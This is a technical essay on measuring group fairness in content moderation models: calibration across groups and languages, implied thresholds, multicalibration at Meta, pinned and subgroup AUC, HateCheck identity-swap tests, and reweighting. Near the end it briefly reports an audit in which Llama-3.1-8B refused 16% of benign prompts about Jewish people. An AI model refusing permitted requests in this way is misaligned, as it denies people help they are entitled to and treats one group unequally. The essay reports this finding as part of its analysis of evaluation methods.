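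Temperature scaling, the standard fix for miscalibration, divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. It barely helped WildGuard on prompts, lowering its average ECE from 14.4% to 14.0%. It is also unsuited to correcting a score that is biased against a group, because it moves all scores towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. Suppose posts in a dialect that score 0.9 are harmful 70% of the time and those that score 0.3 are harmful 10% of the time. A temperature that corrects the first score to 0.7 raises the second to 0.42, further from the correct value of 0.1.

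Newer models are somewhat better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Most guard models read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how likely the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then converts the ratio into a probability.

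That last step assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and Lek and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of each. Real traffic is rarely so balanced. A score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If that ratio is accurate in both groups of the running example, the true probability of harm follows from the base-rate odds:

Group A: 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, or 69%

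Group B: 9 × 0.0526 = 0.47, or 32%

A score can be well calibrated on a balanced benchmark but far too high in live traffic, and the size of the error can differ by group. Differences in the share of harmful content probably also explain part of the variation that Liu and colleagues found between datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on a set of only harmful requests, where any score below 1 is too low. Evaluators should measure calibration on each group's real mix of content, or reweight the benchmark to match it.

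### Calibration across languages

The best recent evidence on groups concerns languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models built to return a probability for each possible answer to a question. The tasks included content safety, general knowledge and choosing software tools. The researchers gave the models the same items in English and in up to 13 other languages, so harder material could not explain the differences between languages. For each model, they found the confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English, then applied the same threshold to the other languages.

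| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

With all tasks combined, accuracy fell in every language, confidence fell by only about half as much on average, and the English threshold let through twice as many errors in Tamil as in English. The mismatch was worse on the safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. On Swahili safety items, accuracy fell by about 15 points and confidence by only about three. Each benchmark had at most 100 items per language, so the results for a single task in one language are rough.

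Recalibrating each language separately with 200 labelled items per language raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 94.7%, and using 500 items raised it to 94.9%. However, fewer answers cleared the new thresholds. In English 85% did, compared with 60% in Tamil, so people would have to check the other 40% of Tamil items. Calibration cannot remove the need for these checks, because the models were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in Tamil.

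A developer who tests a filter on machine-translated English will underestimate the gap between English and other languages. Du and colleagues compared human translations of two benchmarks with translations by a language model, and the models they tested scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On one benchmark, accuracy was 81.2% on human translations, 87.1% on machine translations and 91.2% on the English originals.

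### When calibration requires group membership

Setting a separate threshold for Tamil is uncontroversial, but doing the same for groups of authors means that identical words can get different decisions depending on who posts them. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that ignoring group membership can be less fair. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60%. A court that used one threshold for everyone would detain some women who posed less risk than men it released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and the state's Supreme Court has approved this.

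The closest parallel in moderation is a reclaimed slur, which is often friendly when members of the group use it and hostile when others do. A model that ignores who wrote a post gives both uses the same score, which will be too high for the group's members. Even if a platform knows who belongs to the group, users might reasonably object to a filter that treats them according to their race. It is probably better to look first for context that explains the difference, such as whether the author and recipient regularly talk to each other, and to use group membership only if that fails.

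### Coarse scores and redlining

A calibrated score can hide deliberate discrimination if its designer leaves out information that predicts risk. When American lenders practised redlining, they refused mortgages across whole neighbourhoods without considering whether individual applicants could repay. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) show that a calibrated score permits something similar. In their hypothetical example, an official who wants to release every white defendant ignores the information that separates high-risk white defendants from the rest, and labels them all "average risk". The label is calibrated because 20% of the people who receive it reoffend, whether they are Black or white, but no white defendant reaches the threshold for detention.

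In the running example, suppose the model sends posts to human review at a threshold of 0.15. If the operator gives every post in group A a score of 0.20, the scores are calibrated, because 20% of those posts are harmful. The model then flags all 10,000 posts, including 8,000 benign ones. If the operator gives every post in group B a score of 0.05, the scores are also calibrated, but all 500 harmful posts pass without review. Scoring every post at its group's base rate can therefore keep the scores calibrated while the model flags all of a group's posts or none of them, depending on whether the base rate is above or below the threshold.

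This can happen without anyone intending it. A model that handles a language poorly may give most posts in it a score near the base rate because it has learned little else about them. The error rates would reveal the problem, since group A's false positive rate would be 100% in the first case and group B's false negative rate would be 100% in the second. An evaluation should therefore report these error rates alongside any calibration figure.

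### Multicalibration in production

Multicalibration extends calibration to many overlapping groups at once, such as new accounts, posts in Spanish, and posts in Spanish from new accounts. This makes overly coarse scores easier to detect. If 5% of posts in group B are harmful and every post in the group scores 0.05, the scores are calibrated for the group as a whole but much too low for posts that contain threats. Checking calibration on those posts reveals the error, if the operator has a feature that identifies them.

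The largest published deployment is at Meta, where Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that corrects an existing model's scores. It works in rounds:

1. The method takes each item's score and features, such as country or age.
2. It fits a series of small decision trees that find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are systematically too high or too low, and corrects them.
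3. Because fixing one region can disturb another, it repeats the process on the corrected scores.
4. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data. If even the first round does not help, it leaves the model unchanged.

The operator names the features but does not have to list the groups. Tax and colleagues found that many of Meta's engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, and that engineers would not accept a method that made the model less accurate.

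On 11 public datasets, the method cut multicalibration error by 56% on average. In live tests at Meta, it beat Platt scaling, which fits a single correction curve for all groups, on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of 120 production models, it improved ECE for 86% of them and a summary of precision and recall for 77%. A single correction curve that rises with the score cannot improve that summary because it keeps the posts in the same order, whereas correcting groups separately can move one group's posts above another's.

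Calibration worsened for some of the 120 models, with ECE rising by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth. The researchers inspected some of these models and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as drawing the training and test data from different populations. They do not say whether any of the production models moderated content, and they did not test the method on text. The study is strong evidence that multicalibration is practical at a scale of over a million predictions a second, but weaker evidence that it would fix a hate speech filter.

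Multicalibration error measures the strength of the evidence against calibration in the worst group. A five-point error is strong evidence in a large group but could be chance in a small one, so the metric can miss a small community with badly wrong scores. The evaluation should therefore also report the size of the calibration gap in each group.

### The best threshold for a given cost

Calibration covers the whole range of scores, but an automatic filter makes its contested decisions near the threshold. Bakalar and colleagues therefore compare the implied threshold across groups, which is the probability that an item scored exactly at the threshold is harmful. They first work out what that probability should be.

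Let a wrongful flag cost 1 and a missed harmful post cost c. For a post with probability p of being harmful:

1. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that the flag is wrong.
2. Passing it has an expected cost of p × c, the chance that it is harmful times the cost of missing it.
3. The two are equal when 1 − p = p × c, which gives p = 1/(1 + c).
4. The operator should flag posts above that probability and pass those below it.

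For a spam filter, Bakalar and colleagues suppose that a wrongful flag is ten times as bad as a missed post. Then c is 0.1, and the best threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A post with an 80% chance of being spam should stay up, because the expected harm is 0.2 if the filter flags it and 0.08 if it doesn't. At 95%, the expected harms are 0.05 and 0.095, so the filter should remove the post.

The right threshold depends on whether a flag removes a post or sends it to human review. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a more general formula that accounts for burdens the operator bears whether or not the flag is right, such as the time spent on review. If catching a harmful post is worth 20 reviews, the operator should send reviewers every post with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. A model used for both removal and review therefore has two implied thresholds, and the report should give each one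 by group.

The base rate does not appear in the formula because the rule applies to one post at a time. If group A has a thousand posts with a 91% chance of harm and group B has only ten, the right decision on each of those posts is still the same. Adding many birthday greetings to either group doesn't change these decisions either, because none of the greetings scores near the threshold.

The same raw score can correspond to different probabilities of harm in groups with different base rates. In the LLaDA-Guard calculation, a raw threshold of 0.9 gave an implied threshold of 69% in group A and 32% in group B. To reach an implied threshold of 91% in both groups, the operator would have to set the raw threshold at 0.976 for A and 0.995 for B.

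### Estimating the implied threshold

Almost no post scores exactly at the threshold, so the evaluator has to estimate the share of harmful posts there from posts on either side. Averaging all the posts in a window around the threshold gives the wrong answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the score is perfectly calibrated. Because low scores are more common, the window might contain 400 posts that score 0.75 and 100 that score 0.85. Of these posts, 77% are harmful, but the true figure at the threshold is 80%.

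Bakalar and colleagues correct for this by fitting a line to the posts in the window and reading off its height at the threshold. With s as a post's score, t as the threshold and d as the distance from the threshold to the edge of the window, they fit

harmful (1 or 0) = β₀ + β₁ × (s − t) + error

and give each post the weight [1 − (|s − t|/d)³]³. The estimate is β₀. In the example, the line passes through 75% and 85% and gives 80% at the threshold. The weights make the nearest posts count most. A post at the threshold has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way 0.02.

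Suppose the operator is aiming for a threshold of 91%, and the estimated implied thresholds are 90% for group A and 75% for group B. In effect, the operator is treating a wrongful flag as nine times as bad as a missed harmful post in group A, but only three times as bad in group B. If nobody chose that difference, something has gone wrong in the model. Bakalar and colleagues advise looking for the cause, such as too little training data or faulty inputs, and warn that forcing parity during training can hide the problem and make the model less accurate.

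### What equal implied thresholds hide

The implied threshold does not measure total harm. A model that works poorly for group B might give low scores to most of the group's 500 harmful posts and flag only 50 of them. If posts at the threshold are still 91% likely to be harmful, the group's implied threshold is perfect even though 450 harmful posts stay up.

Errors far from the threshold don't affect an estimate of a group's implied threshold that uses only posts in a window of scores around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.91 and a window from 0.86 to 0.96, the estimate would not change if the model gave friendly banter in one dialect a score of 0.99, or gave coded threats against one group a score of 0.10. Checking calibration across the full range of scores can reveal such mistakes, if the labels are right and the evaluator has defined the groups narrowly enough.

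The comparison also assumes that each kind of error is equally harmful in every group. Bakalar and colleagues state this as a condition, and accept that a platform might decide, for example, that wrongly removing women's posts is worse than wrongly removing men's. If a missed threat does twice as much damage to people in one group because they are more likely to face violence, c rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for that group and the best threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.83. Equal implied thresholds would then protect that group too little. No statistic can test the assumption, so the report should state the weights the operator gave to each error and who chose them.

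The assumption is easiest to defend when both kinds of error affect the same community. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that if the harm from errors stays within each community and is about equal for everyone, the single threshold that is best overall is also best for each community. Those conditions roughly hold for groups defined by language, but not for groups of authors.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

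Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but he thinks calibration is necessary once the operator has set appropriate thresholds. On his account, any procedure that relies on predictions risks wrong decisions about people, and to be fair, the operator must give proper weight to their interests when setting the threshold. If the score overstates one group's risk, that group's members face a stricter threshold than the operator intended. Calibration is not sufficient for fairness, as the redlining example shows.

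Hellman, by contrast, holds that equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe, while fairness concerns what to do. Loi and Heitz (2022) reply in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which for their purposes requires that a practice leave one group worse off than another.

In their first example, Ann and Bob use scores from a film recommender to decide what to watch, and the scores are calibrated only for women. Each watches any film with a score above 0.5, gaining 1 if they like it and losing 1 if they don't. Bob will watch films he should have skipped and skip films he would have enjoyed, so the service discriminates against men. Equal error rates would not necessarily help. If Bob's mistaken choices are films he has a 10% chance of liking, he loses an average of 0.8 on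 each, while Ann loses an average of only 0.2 on each of hers if she has a 40% chance of liking them.

In Loi and Heitz's second example, a judge decides on parole. The only harm they count is keeping people in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge uses different thresholds for men and women so that both suffer this harm equally often. The "high risk" label is then right more often for one sex than the other, so it is not calibrated between them. Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, because neither sex is worse off on average.

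The second example is less convincing as a case against calibration. The judge can start from a calibrated score, and the reliability of the label then differs between the sexes, much as precision differs between groups in moderation. The real disagreement is about the separate thresholds. A man and a woman with the same chance of reoffending may get different decisions, and Long would say that the one who stays in prison has a complaint. That person has no complaint under Loi and Heitz's definition, because it compares group averages.

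Their result also depends on which people they average over. They acknowledge that if the comparison covers all prisoners instead of only those who would not reoffend, equal harm no longer means equal error rates. The same problem arises in the running example, where Model Y wrongly flags 5% of benign posts in both groups, but these make up 4% of all posts in group A and 4.75% in group B.

A filter whose strictness users set themselves is like the film recommender. Someone who chooses to hide anything above 0.7 relies on that number, and is worse off if 0.7 means something different in their language. Automatic removal is closer to the judge's case, where an operator may have good reasons to treat a group more leniently. But Bakalar and colleagues argue that fairness concerns should change how an operator uses predictions, not the predictions themselves. If the score is calibrated and the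 leniency is applied through a separate threshold, anyone can see how large the leniency is and argue about it, which is harder when it is built into the score and looks like an ordinary prediction.

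## Summary scores and controlled comparisons between groups

An error table has four counts per group, so a report on twenty groups has eighty counts, even before any rates. Evaluators therefore want one number per group. The usual summary scores depend on both the group's base rate and the model's performance, and different scores can give different results for which group the model serves better. Evaluators can also change the test data, giving every group the same sentences or the same mix of content, so that differences in content can't affect the comparison.

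### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model classifies correctly. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is twice the number of right flags, divided by the sum of twice the right flags, the wrong flags and the missed posts. For group A, that is 3,200 / (3,200 + 400 + 400), or 0.80.

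| | Group A, both models | Group B, model X | Group B, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy of a model that flags nothing | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Model Y has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups. For group B, its F1 score is much lower and its accuracy slightly higher, entirely because the groups have different base rates.

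F1 is lower in group B because precision is lower. Accuracy is higher because a larger share of group B's posts are benign, and the model classifies 95% of benign posts correctly but only 80% of harmful ones. When harmful content is rare, accuracy barely depends on whether the model detects it. A filter that flagged nothing in group B would be more accurate than model Y. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a rule that never flags anything is 99% accurate because only 1% of the cases are positive.

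F1 leaves out the benign posts that the model correctly passes, so easy posts can't inflate it. Another 9,500 birthday greetings would raise model Y's accuracy in group B to 97% and leave its F1 at 0.58. For the same reason, F1 can't reveal a gap in false positive rates. Model X has an F1 of 0.80 in both groups, although it is nearly five times as likely to flag a benign post from group A. Any model with equal precision and equal false negative rates across groups has equal F1, so an evaluator who compares groups by F1 is in effect choosing predictive parity over equalised odds, probably without realising it.

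Very different filters can also have the same F1. A score of 0.80 might mean that precision and recall are both 80%, or that the filter catches every harmful post but a third of its flags are wrong.

A common variant, macro-F1, averages the F1 for harmful posts with the F1 for benign ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that macro-F1 still depends on the base rate. For example, model Y has a macro-F1 of 0.88 in group A and 0.78 in group B. The paper instead recommends balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of harmful and benign posts that the model gets right. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, but it also doesn't change if the two error rates are swapped. If model Y flagged 20% of benign posts and missed 5% of harmful ones, rather than flagging 5% and missing 20%, its balanced accuracy would still be 87.5%, but group B would have 1,900 wrong flags instead of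 475.

Baygin and colleagues examined which of 22 measures derived from the error table change when only the base rate changes. Half of them do, including accuracy, precision and F1. Evaluators can use these results to see which scores are unsafe for comparing groups with different base rates.

### Accuracy parity

Some researchers nevertheless propose accuracy parity, or equal accuracy across groups, as a fairness standard. In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025) defend it for target-group detection, which means working out which groups a post is about. They argue that mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so both errors should count equally. They accept that accuracy parity is usually a poor fit for decisions such as bail and loans, because one kind of error is worse than the other. It is usually a poor fit for moderation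 for the same reason.

Gupta and colleagues also show that accuracy parity conflicts with equalised odds. If two groups have the same false positive and false negative rates, then

accuracy in A − accuracy in B = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (FPR − FNR)

For model Y this is 0.15 × (0.05 − 0.20), or −2.25 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 92% and 94.25%. According to their theorem, both standards can hold only if base rates are equal or the model guesses at random. The formula shows a further exception, because the gap also disappears when the two error rates are equal. A model that wrongly flags 10% of benign posts and misses 10% of harmful ones is 90% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates. One of their examples comes close to this, with error rates of 23% and 23% in one group, about 23% and 25% in the other, and 77% accuracy in both.

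They trained a model with a penalty for unequal errors across seven racial groups. The gap in balanced accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 21.9 points to 5.5. Balanced accuracy rose from 65% to 79% on posts about Native Americans and fell from 87% to 84% on posts about Black people. The experiment is good evidence that the training method works, but it doesn't support choosing accuracy parity over equalised odds, because balanced accuracy doesn't conflict with equalised odds.

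### Flag rates without labels

Labels are expensive, so some audits compare only flag rates, the share of each group's posts that the model flags. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates, as a standard choice when the auditor sees only a language model's decisions. It also warns that unrepresentative queries can make an audit overstate or understate the gap between groups.

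*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compares flag rates for four commercial services: OpenAI Moderation, Perspective, Google's Natural Language service and Clarifai. Most of its test data are public comments that mention an identity, and it compares comments about one majority group with comments about all the others. OpenAI's service had gaps in flag rate of 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

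Base rates could account for part of the largest gap. In Civil Comments, 22.8% of comments mentioning heterosexual people are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those mentioning gay people, so a perfect model would have a gap of nearly 6 points. The measured gap is more than twice that, which suggests something else contributed, though the two comparisons don't use exactly the same comments. Achara and Chhabra give only the size of each gap, so readers can't tell which group the service flagged more. Achara and Chhabra could also have calculated error rates, because the comments came with toxicity labels.

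They describe a smaller gap as fairer, even though their own baseline, which flags comments by coin toss, has a gap of almost zero and makes worthless decisions. Google's service came closest to this baseline.

To control for content, Achara and Chhabra repeated the comparison on comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the people mentioned. This is a weak control because the negative category covered 67% of all comments and presumably included both insults and civil criticism, so the share of toxic comments within it could still differ between groups. The results also depended on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed Perspective's gaps and widened Google's. Gaps are small when a model flags nearly everything or almost nothing, so moving the threshold can widen or narrow them.

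Flag rates are more useful alongside a base rate. Model Y flags 8.75% of group B's posts, but only 5% of the posts are harmful, so it must wrongly flag at least 3.75% of the group's posts. Its false positive rate is therefore at least 3.9% and its precision at most 57%, and calculating these limits doesn't require checking any individual flags. In group A, the flag rate and the base rate are both 20%, so the same calculation gives a minimum of zero wrong flags.

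### AUC and the problem with pinned AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful post higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three benign posts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two harmful posts score 0.5 and 0.9. The harmful post scores higher in five of the six harmful-benign pairs (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

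AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on a threshold. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Baygin and colleagues built three sets of probabilities with the same AUC of 0.825 but with calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.52 means the probabilities are much too extreme.

Calculating AUC separately for each group can miss a serious bias. For example, if benign posts score 0.1 and harmful posts 0.4 in one group, while benign posts score 0.5 and harmful posts 0.9 in another, both groups have a perfect AUC of 1. But a shared threshold of 0.45 would miss every harmful post in the first group and flag every benign post in the second.

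Jigsaw researchers introduced pinned AUC in 2018 to detect such shifts. It is the AUC of a mixture of a group's posts and an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed that the measure depends on the group's base rate. They used 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, and an early Perspective model known to overreact to the word "gay". When they randomly deleted half of the benign sentences among the 1,514 containing that word, the model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model hadn't changed.

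The cause is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. The benign post and the harmful post in a pair can each come from the group or from the background, and each of the four combinations is weighted by its share of the pairs. The model did poorly at distinguishing benign sentences containing "gay" from toxic background sentences, with an AUC of only 0.57. The deletion reduced these pairs from 25% of the total to 17%. It also increased the share of pairs with a toxic sentence about gay people and a benign background sentence, which the model ordered almost perfectly, from 25% to 34%.

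The same team therefore recommended reporting three of the component AUCs separately:

| Measure | Benign posts from | Harmful posts from | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The group | Everyone else | Wrong flags on the group's posts |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Everyone else | The group | Missed harm in the group's posts |

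Each measure takes all its benign posts from one source and all its harmful posts from one source, so the proportion of harmful posts does not affect it. For the word "homosexual", the early Perspective model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It could tell toxic from benign sentences when both contained the word, but a benign sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later model, trained on more benign examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found lower values and larger differences between groups than on the templates, and the later model improved mostly on short comments.

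All three measures still don't show the error rates at the threshold in use. Suppose benign posts about a group score between 0.4 and 0.5, other benign posts score below 0.3, and every harmful post scores above 0.7. All three AUCs are 1. The filter makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.35 it flags every benign post about the group and no other benign post. An operator that wants to send many posts to human review might well choose the lower threshold.

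Borkan and colleagues added two measures, the average equality gaps, which compare the scores of the group's benign posts with those of other benign posts, and the scores of its harmful posts with those of other harmful posts. In the example above, the gap for benign posts would be 0.5, the largest possible. But this figure doesn't depend on the threshold either, so it would be just as high for the filter that makes no mistakes. The gaps can also be almost zero when a group's scores differ from everyone else's only in being more spread out, even though this would put more of its benign posts above a high threshold.

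Researchers still use the three AUCs. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) reports each as a generalised mean over all groups. Having one number per measure makes models easy to rank, but readers can't see which group has the worst result, which is what measuring groups separately was meant to show.

### Identity-swap and template tests

A more direct way to remove the effect of base rates is to test the model on the same sentences with different groups' names in them. HateCheck, a public English test suite from 2021, has 3,728 short cases that test 29 functions, such as threats, slurs and quotations of hate speech. It covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The full suite doesn't quite equalise base rates, because some cases exist only for certain groups. About 68% of the cases about gay people are hateful, compared with 77% of those about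 trans people, according to counts in *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025).

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this by using only the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. Every group therefore has the same wording and the same base rate of 77%. To calculate a group's excess error rate, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from that group's error on each template, then averaged the differences. In September 2026 they tested four language models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

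All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck. But Hy4's false negative rate was about 9% for hateful templates about women and averaged about 1% for the same templates about other groups, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its stated reasons showed this contrast in 22 of 30 missed templates. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision, but the decisions differed regardless.

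Giving the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably help. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and the model therefore treated it as unprotected.

False positives followed a different pattern. GLM flagged 10.4% of all the benign cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on the shared templates its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Wang and Song conclude that the gap reflects the benchmark's composition more than the model's treatment of identity. That explanation seems right, but the model still harms people when it removes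 their friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. The shared templates leave out those posts because no equivalent exists for every group, so the controlled comparison doesn't measure a harm that falls mainly on a few groups.

Swap tests assume that changing the group's name doesn't change the correct label. This assumption can fail because some attacks only make sense for certain groups. "Go back where you came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense as an attack on disabled people. The policy may also protect some groups and not others. Willats and colleagues refilled HateCheck's templates with Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people, giving each group the same 354 hateful and 106 benign cases. With only its hate speech category switched on, Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, had an F1 of 0.65 for homeless people, 0.33 for furries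 and 0.21 for Trump voters. These F1 scores are comparable because the base rates are equal, but the low ones count as failures only if the operator's policy covers those groups.

Error rates also depend on which of a service's categories the evaluation counts. In the same tests, from April and May 2025, when Willats and colleagues counted only the hate categories of OpenAI's moderation service, it missed none of HateCheck's hateful cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. When they counted every category, it flagged 35% of the benign cases. Some of those flags are probably defensible, since HateCheck labels personal abuse such as "You are human garbage" as benign if it targets no protected group.

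This control makes the tests less realistic. Template sentences are short and mostly blunt, and three quarters of them are hateful, so they can't measure precision on live traffic. HateCheck has also been public for five years, so a near-perfect score may partly reflect training on it. Template tests are best for finding a specific fault, such as the missed hate against women, and a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model treats real posts equally.

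### What the best possible model would do

Real posts differ between groups in ways that templates remove, and some gaps in error rates would remain even with a flawless model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which gaps to expect. Their ideal model gives each item its true probability of being positive, given the model's input. They don't discuss moderation, but their cases apply easily to it if the input is the text of a post and the outcome is whether the post is harmful.

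Under covariate shift, the groups post different things, but a given text is equally likely to be harmful in either group. For example, one community might argue more heatedly than another. The best model is then calibrated in both groups without knowing which group a post comes from. Its error rates still generally differ between the groups, because the more heated community has more posts near the threshold.

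Under label shift, the groups differ only in how much of their content is harmful. Harmful posts look the same in both groups, and so do benign ones. This might happen if a bot network sent the same scams to two similar forums but sent more of them to one. Any model that uses only the text has the same false positive rate in both groups and the same false negative rate. It can't be calibrated in both groups, though, because the same text is more likely to be a scam on the forum that receives more scams. A model that also uses the forum as an input can correct its scores, but the correction makes the error rates unequal.

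In the remaining cases, the same words mean different things in different groups, as with reclaimed slurs, or harmful posts take different forms, as when attacks on one group mostly use coded language. No model given only the text can be expected to have either property in these cases.

| How the groups differ | Best model that sees only the text | Best model that also sees the group |
|---|---|---|
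| Different posts, same meaning (covariate shift) | Calibrated, unequal error rates | Calibrated, unequal error rates |
| Different base rates, similar harmful posts and similar benign posts (label shift) | Equal error rates, not calibrated | Calibrated, unequal error rates |
| Different meanings or different forms of harm | Neither | Calibrated, unequal error rates |

The entries describe what to expect in general, but a particular dataset could satisfy a condition by chance. Model Y fits the pattern for label shift. Model X doesn't, so if the groups differed only in their base rates, its unequal false positive rates would mean it was using group membership somehow.

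When the text itself reveals the group, the two kinds of model no longer differ. A model can tell French from Turkish without extra information, so for groups defined by language, the best model is calibrated and usually has unequal error rates.

An evaluator can partly test which case applies by training one model with group membership as an input and one without it. If membership improves the predictions, covariate shift is unlikely. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on Californian census data. Adding race and ethnicity barely improved predictions of whether people earned over $50,000, but it improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly every group.

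### Reweighting to a common mix of content

If a difference in content explains a gap, the gap should disappear once the groups have the same mix. Pfohl and colleagues check this as follows:

1. Choose what to hold constant, such as the type of post, its true label or its score.
2. For each item in the whole dataset, estimate the probability that an item like it belongs to group A, and use that probability as its weight.
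3. Calculate the error rate on the weighted dataset, which now has group A's mix of content.
4. Subtract the result from group A's actual error rate. A difference near zero means that the mix explains group A's figure.

Model X has false positive rates of 5% in group A and 1.05% in group B. Suppose people have sorted the benign posts into easy and borderline, and the model never flags an easy one. The table gives two possible breakdowns, both consistent with model X's error table.

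| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign posts | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Actual false positive rate | 5% | 1.05% |
| Breakdown 1: borderline posts, and how many the model flags | 1,600, of which 400 | 400, of which 100 |
| Breakdown 1: rate on the weighted dataset | 5% | 1.05% |
| Breakdown 2: borderline posts, and how many the model flags | 800, of which 400 | 400, of which 100 |
| Breakdown 2: rate on the weighted dataset | 4.2% | 1.75% |

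In breakdown 1, the model flags 500 of the two groups' combined 2,000 borderline posts. Group A wrote 1,600 of the 2,000, so each borderline post gets a weight of 0.8. The weighted dataset has 500 × 0.8 = 400 flags among 8,000 posts, or 5%, which is group A's actual rate. The model flags a quarter of borderline posts in each group, so the whole gap comes from group A having more of them.

In breakdown 2, the weight is 800/1,200, or two thirds, and the weighted rate is 333/8,000, or 4.2%. Group A's actual rate is 0.8 points higher, so the mix of posts doesn't fully explain group A's higher rate. The model also flags half of group A's borderline posts but only a quarter of group B's. The 0.8-point difference looks small because the weighted dataset still includes group A's own posts. If a tenth of the benign posts were borderline in both groups, the false positive rates would be 5% for group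 A and 2.5% for group B.

Evaluators can also reweight group A to match everyone else, which requires dividing by the probability in step 2. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this because it can make the result unstable. If group A writes only 1% of a certain kind of post, each of its few examples gets a weight of 100.

Holding the true label constant gives the groups a common base rate, which makes Model Y's precision, accuracy and F1 equal in the two groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of chatbots' refusals, similarly adjusted for the toxicity of the prompts about each group. The adjustment showed that differences in the prompts had inflated some of the raw gaps. The adjusted gaps were at most 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for a model called Teuken. The audit also found that a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish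 people, so evaluators still need to look at benign content separately.

Reweighting can hide real problems. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it can't separate unavoidable errors from those of a badly trained model. In breakdown 1, a better model might flag only a twentieth of borderline posts. Group A suffers most from the existing model's weakness, yet the adjusted gap is zero. The sorting into easy and borderline can also be biased, for instance if annotators call posts borderline because the dialect is unfamiliar. Reweighting would then remove the dialect's effect from the gap, as if dialect were a legitimate reason for more wrong flags. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary results by group, and choosing what to control for based on knowledge of how the data arose.

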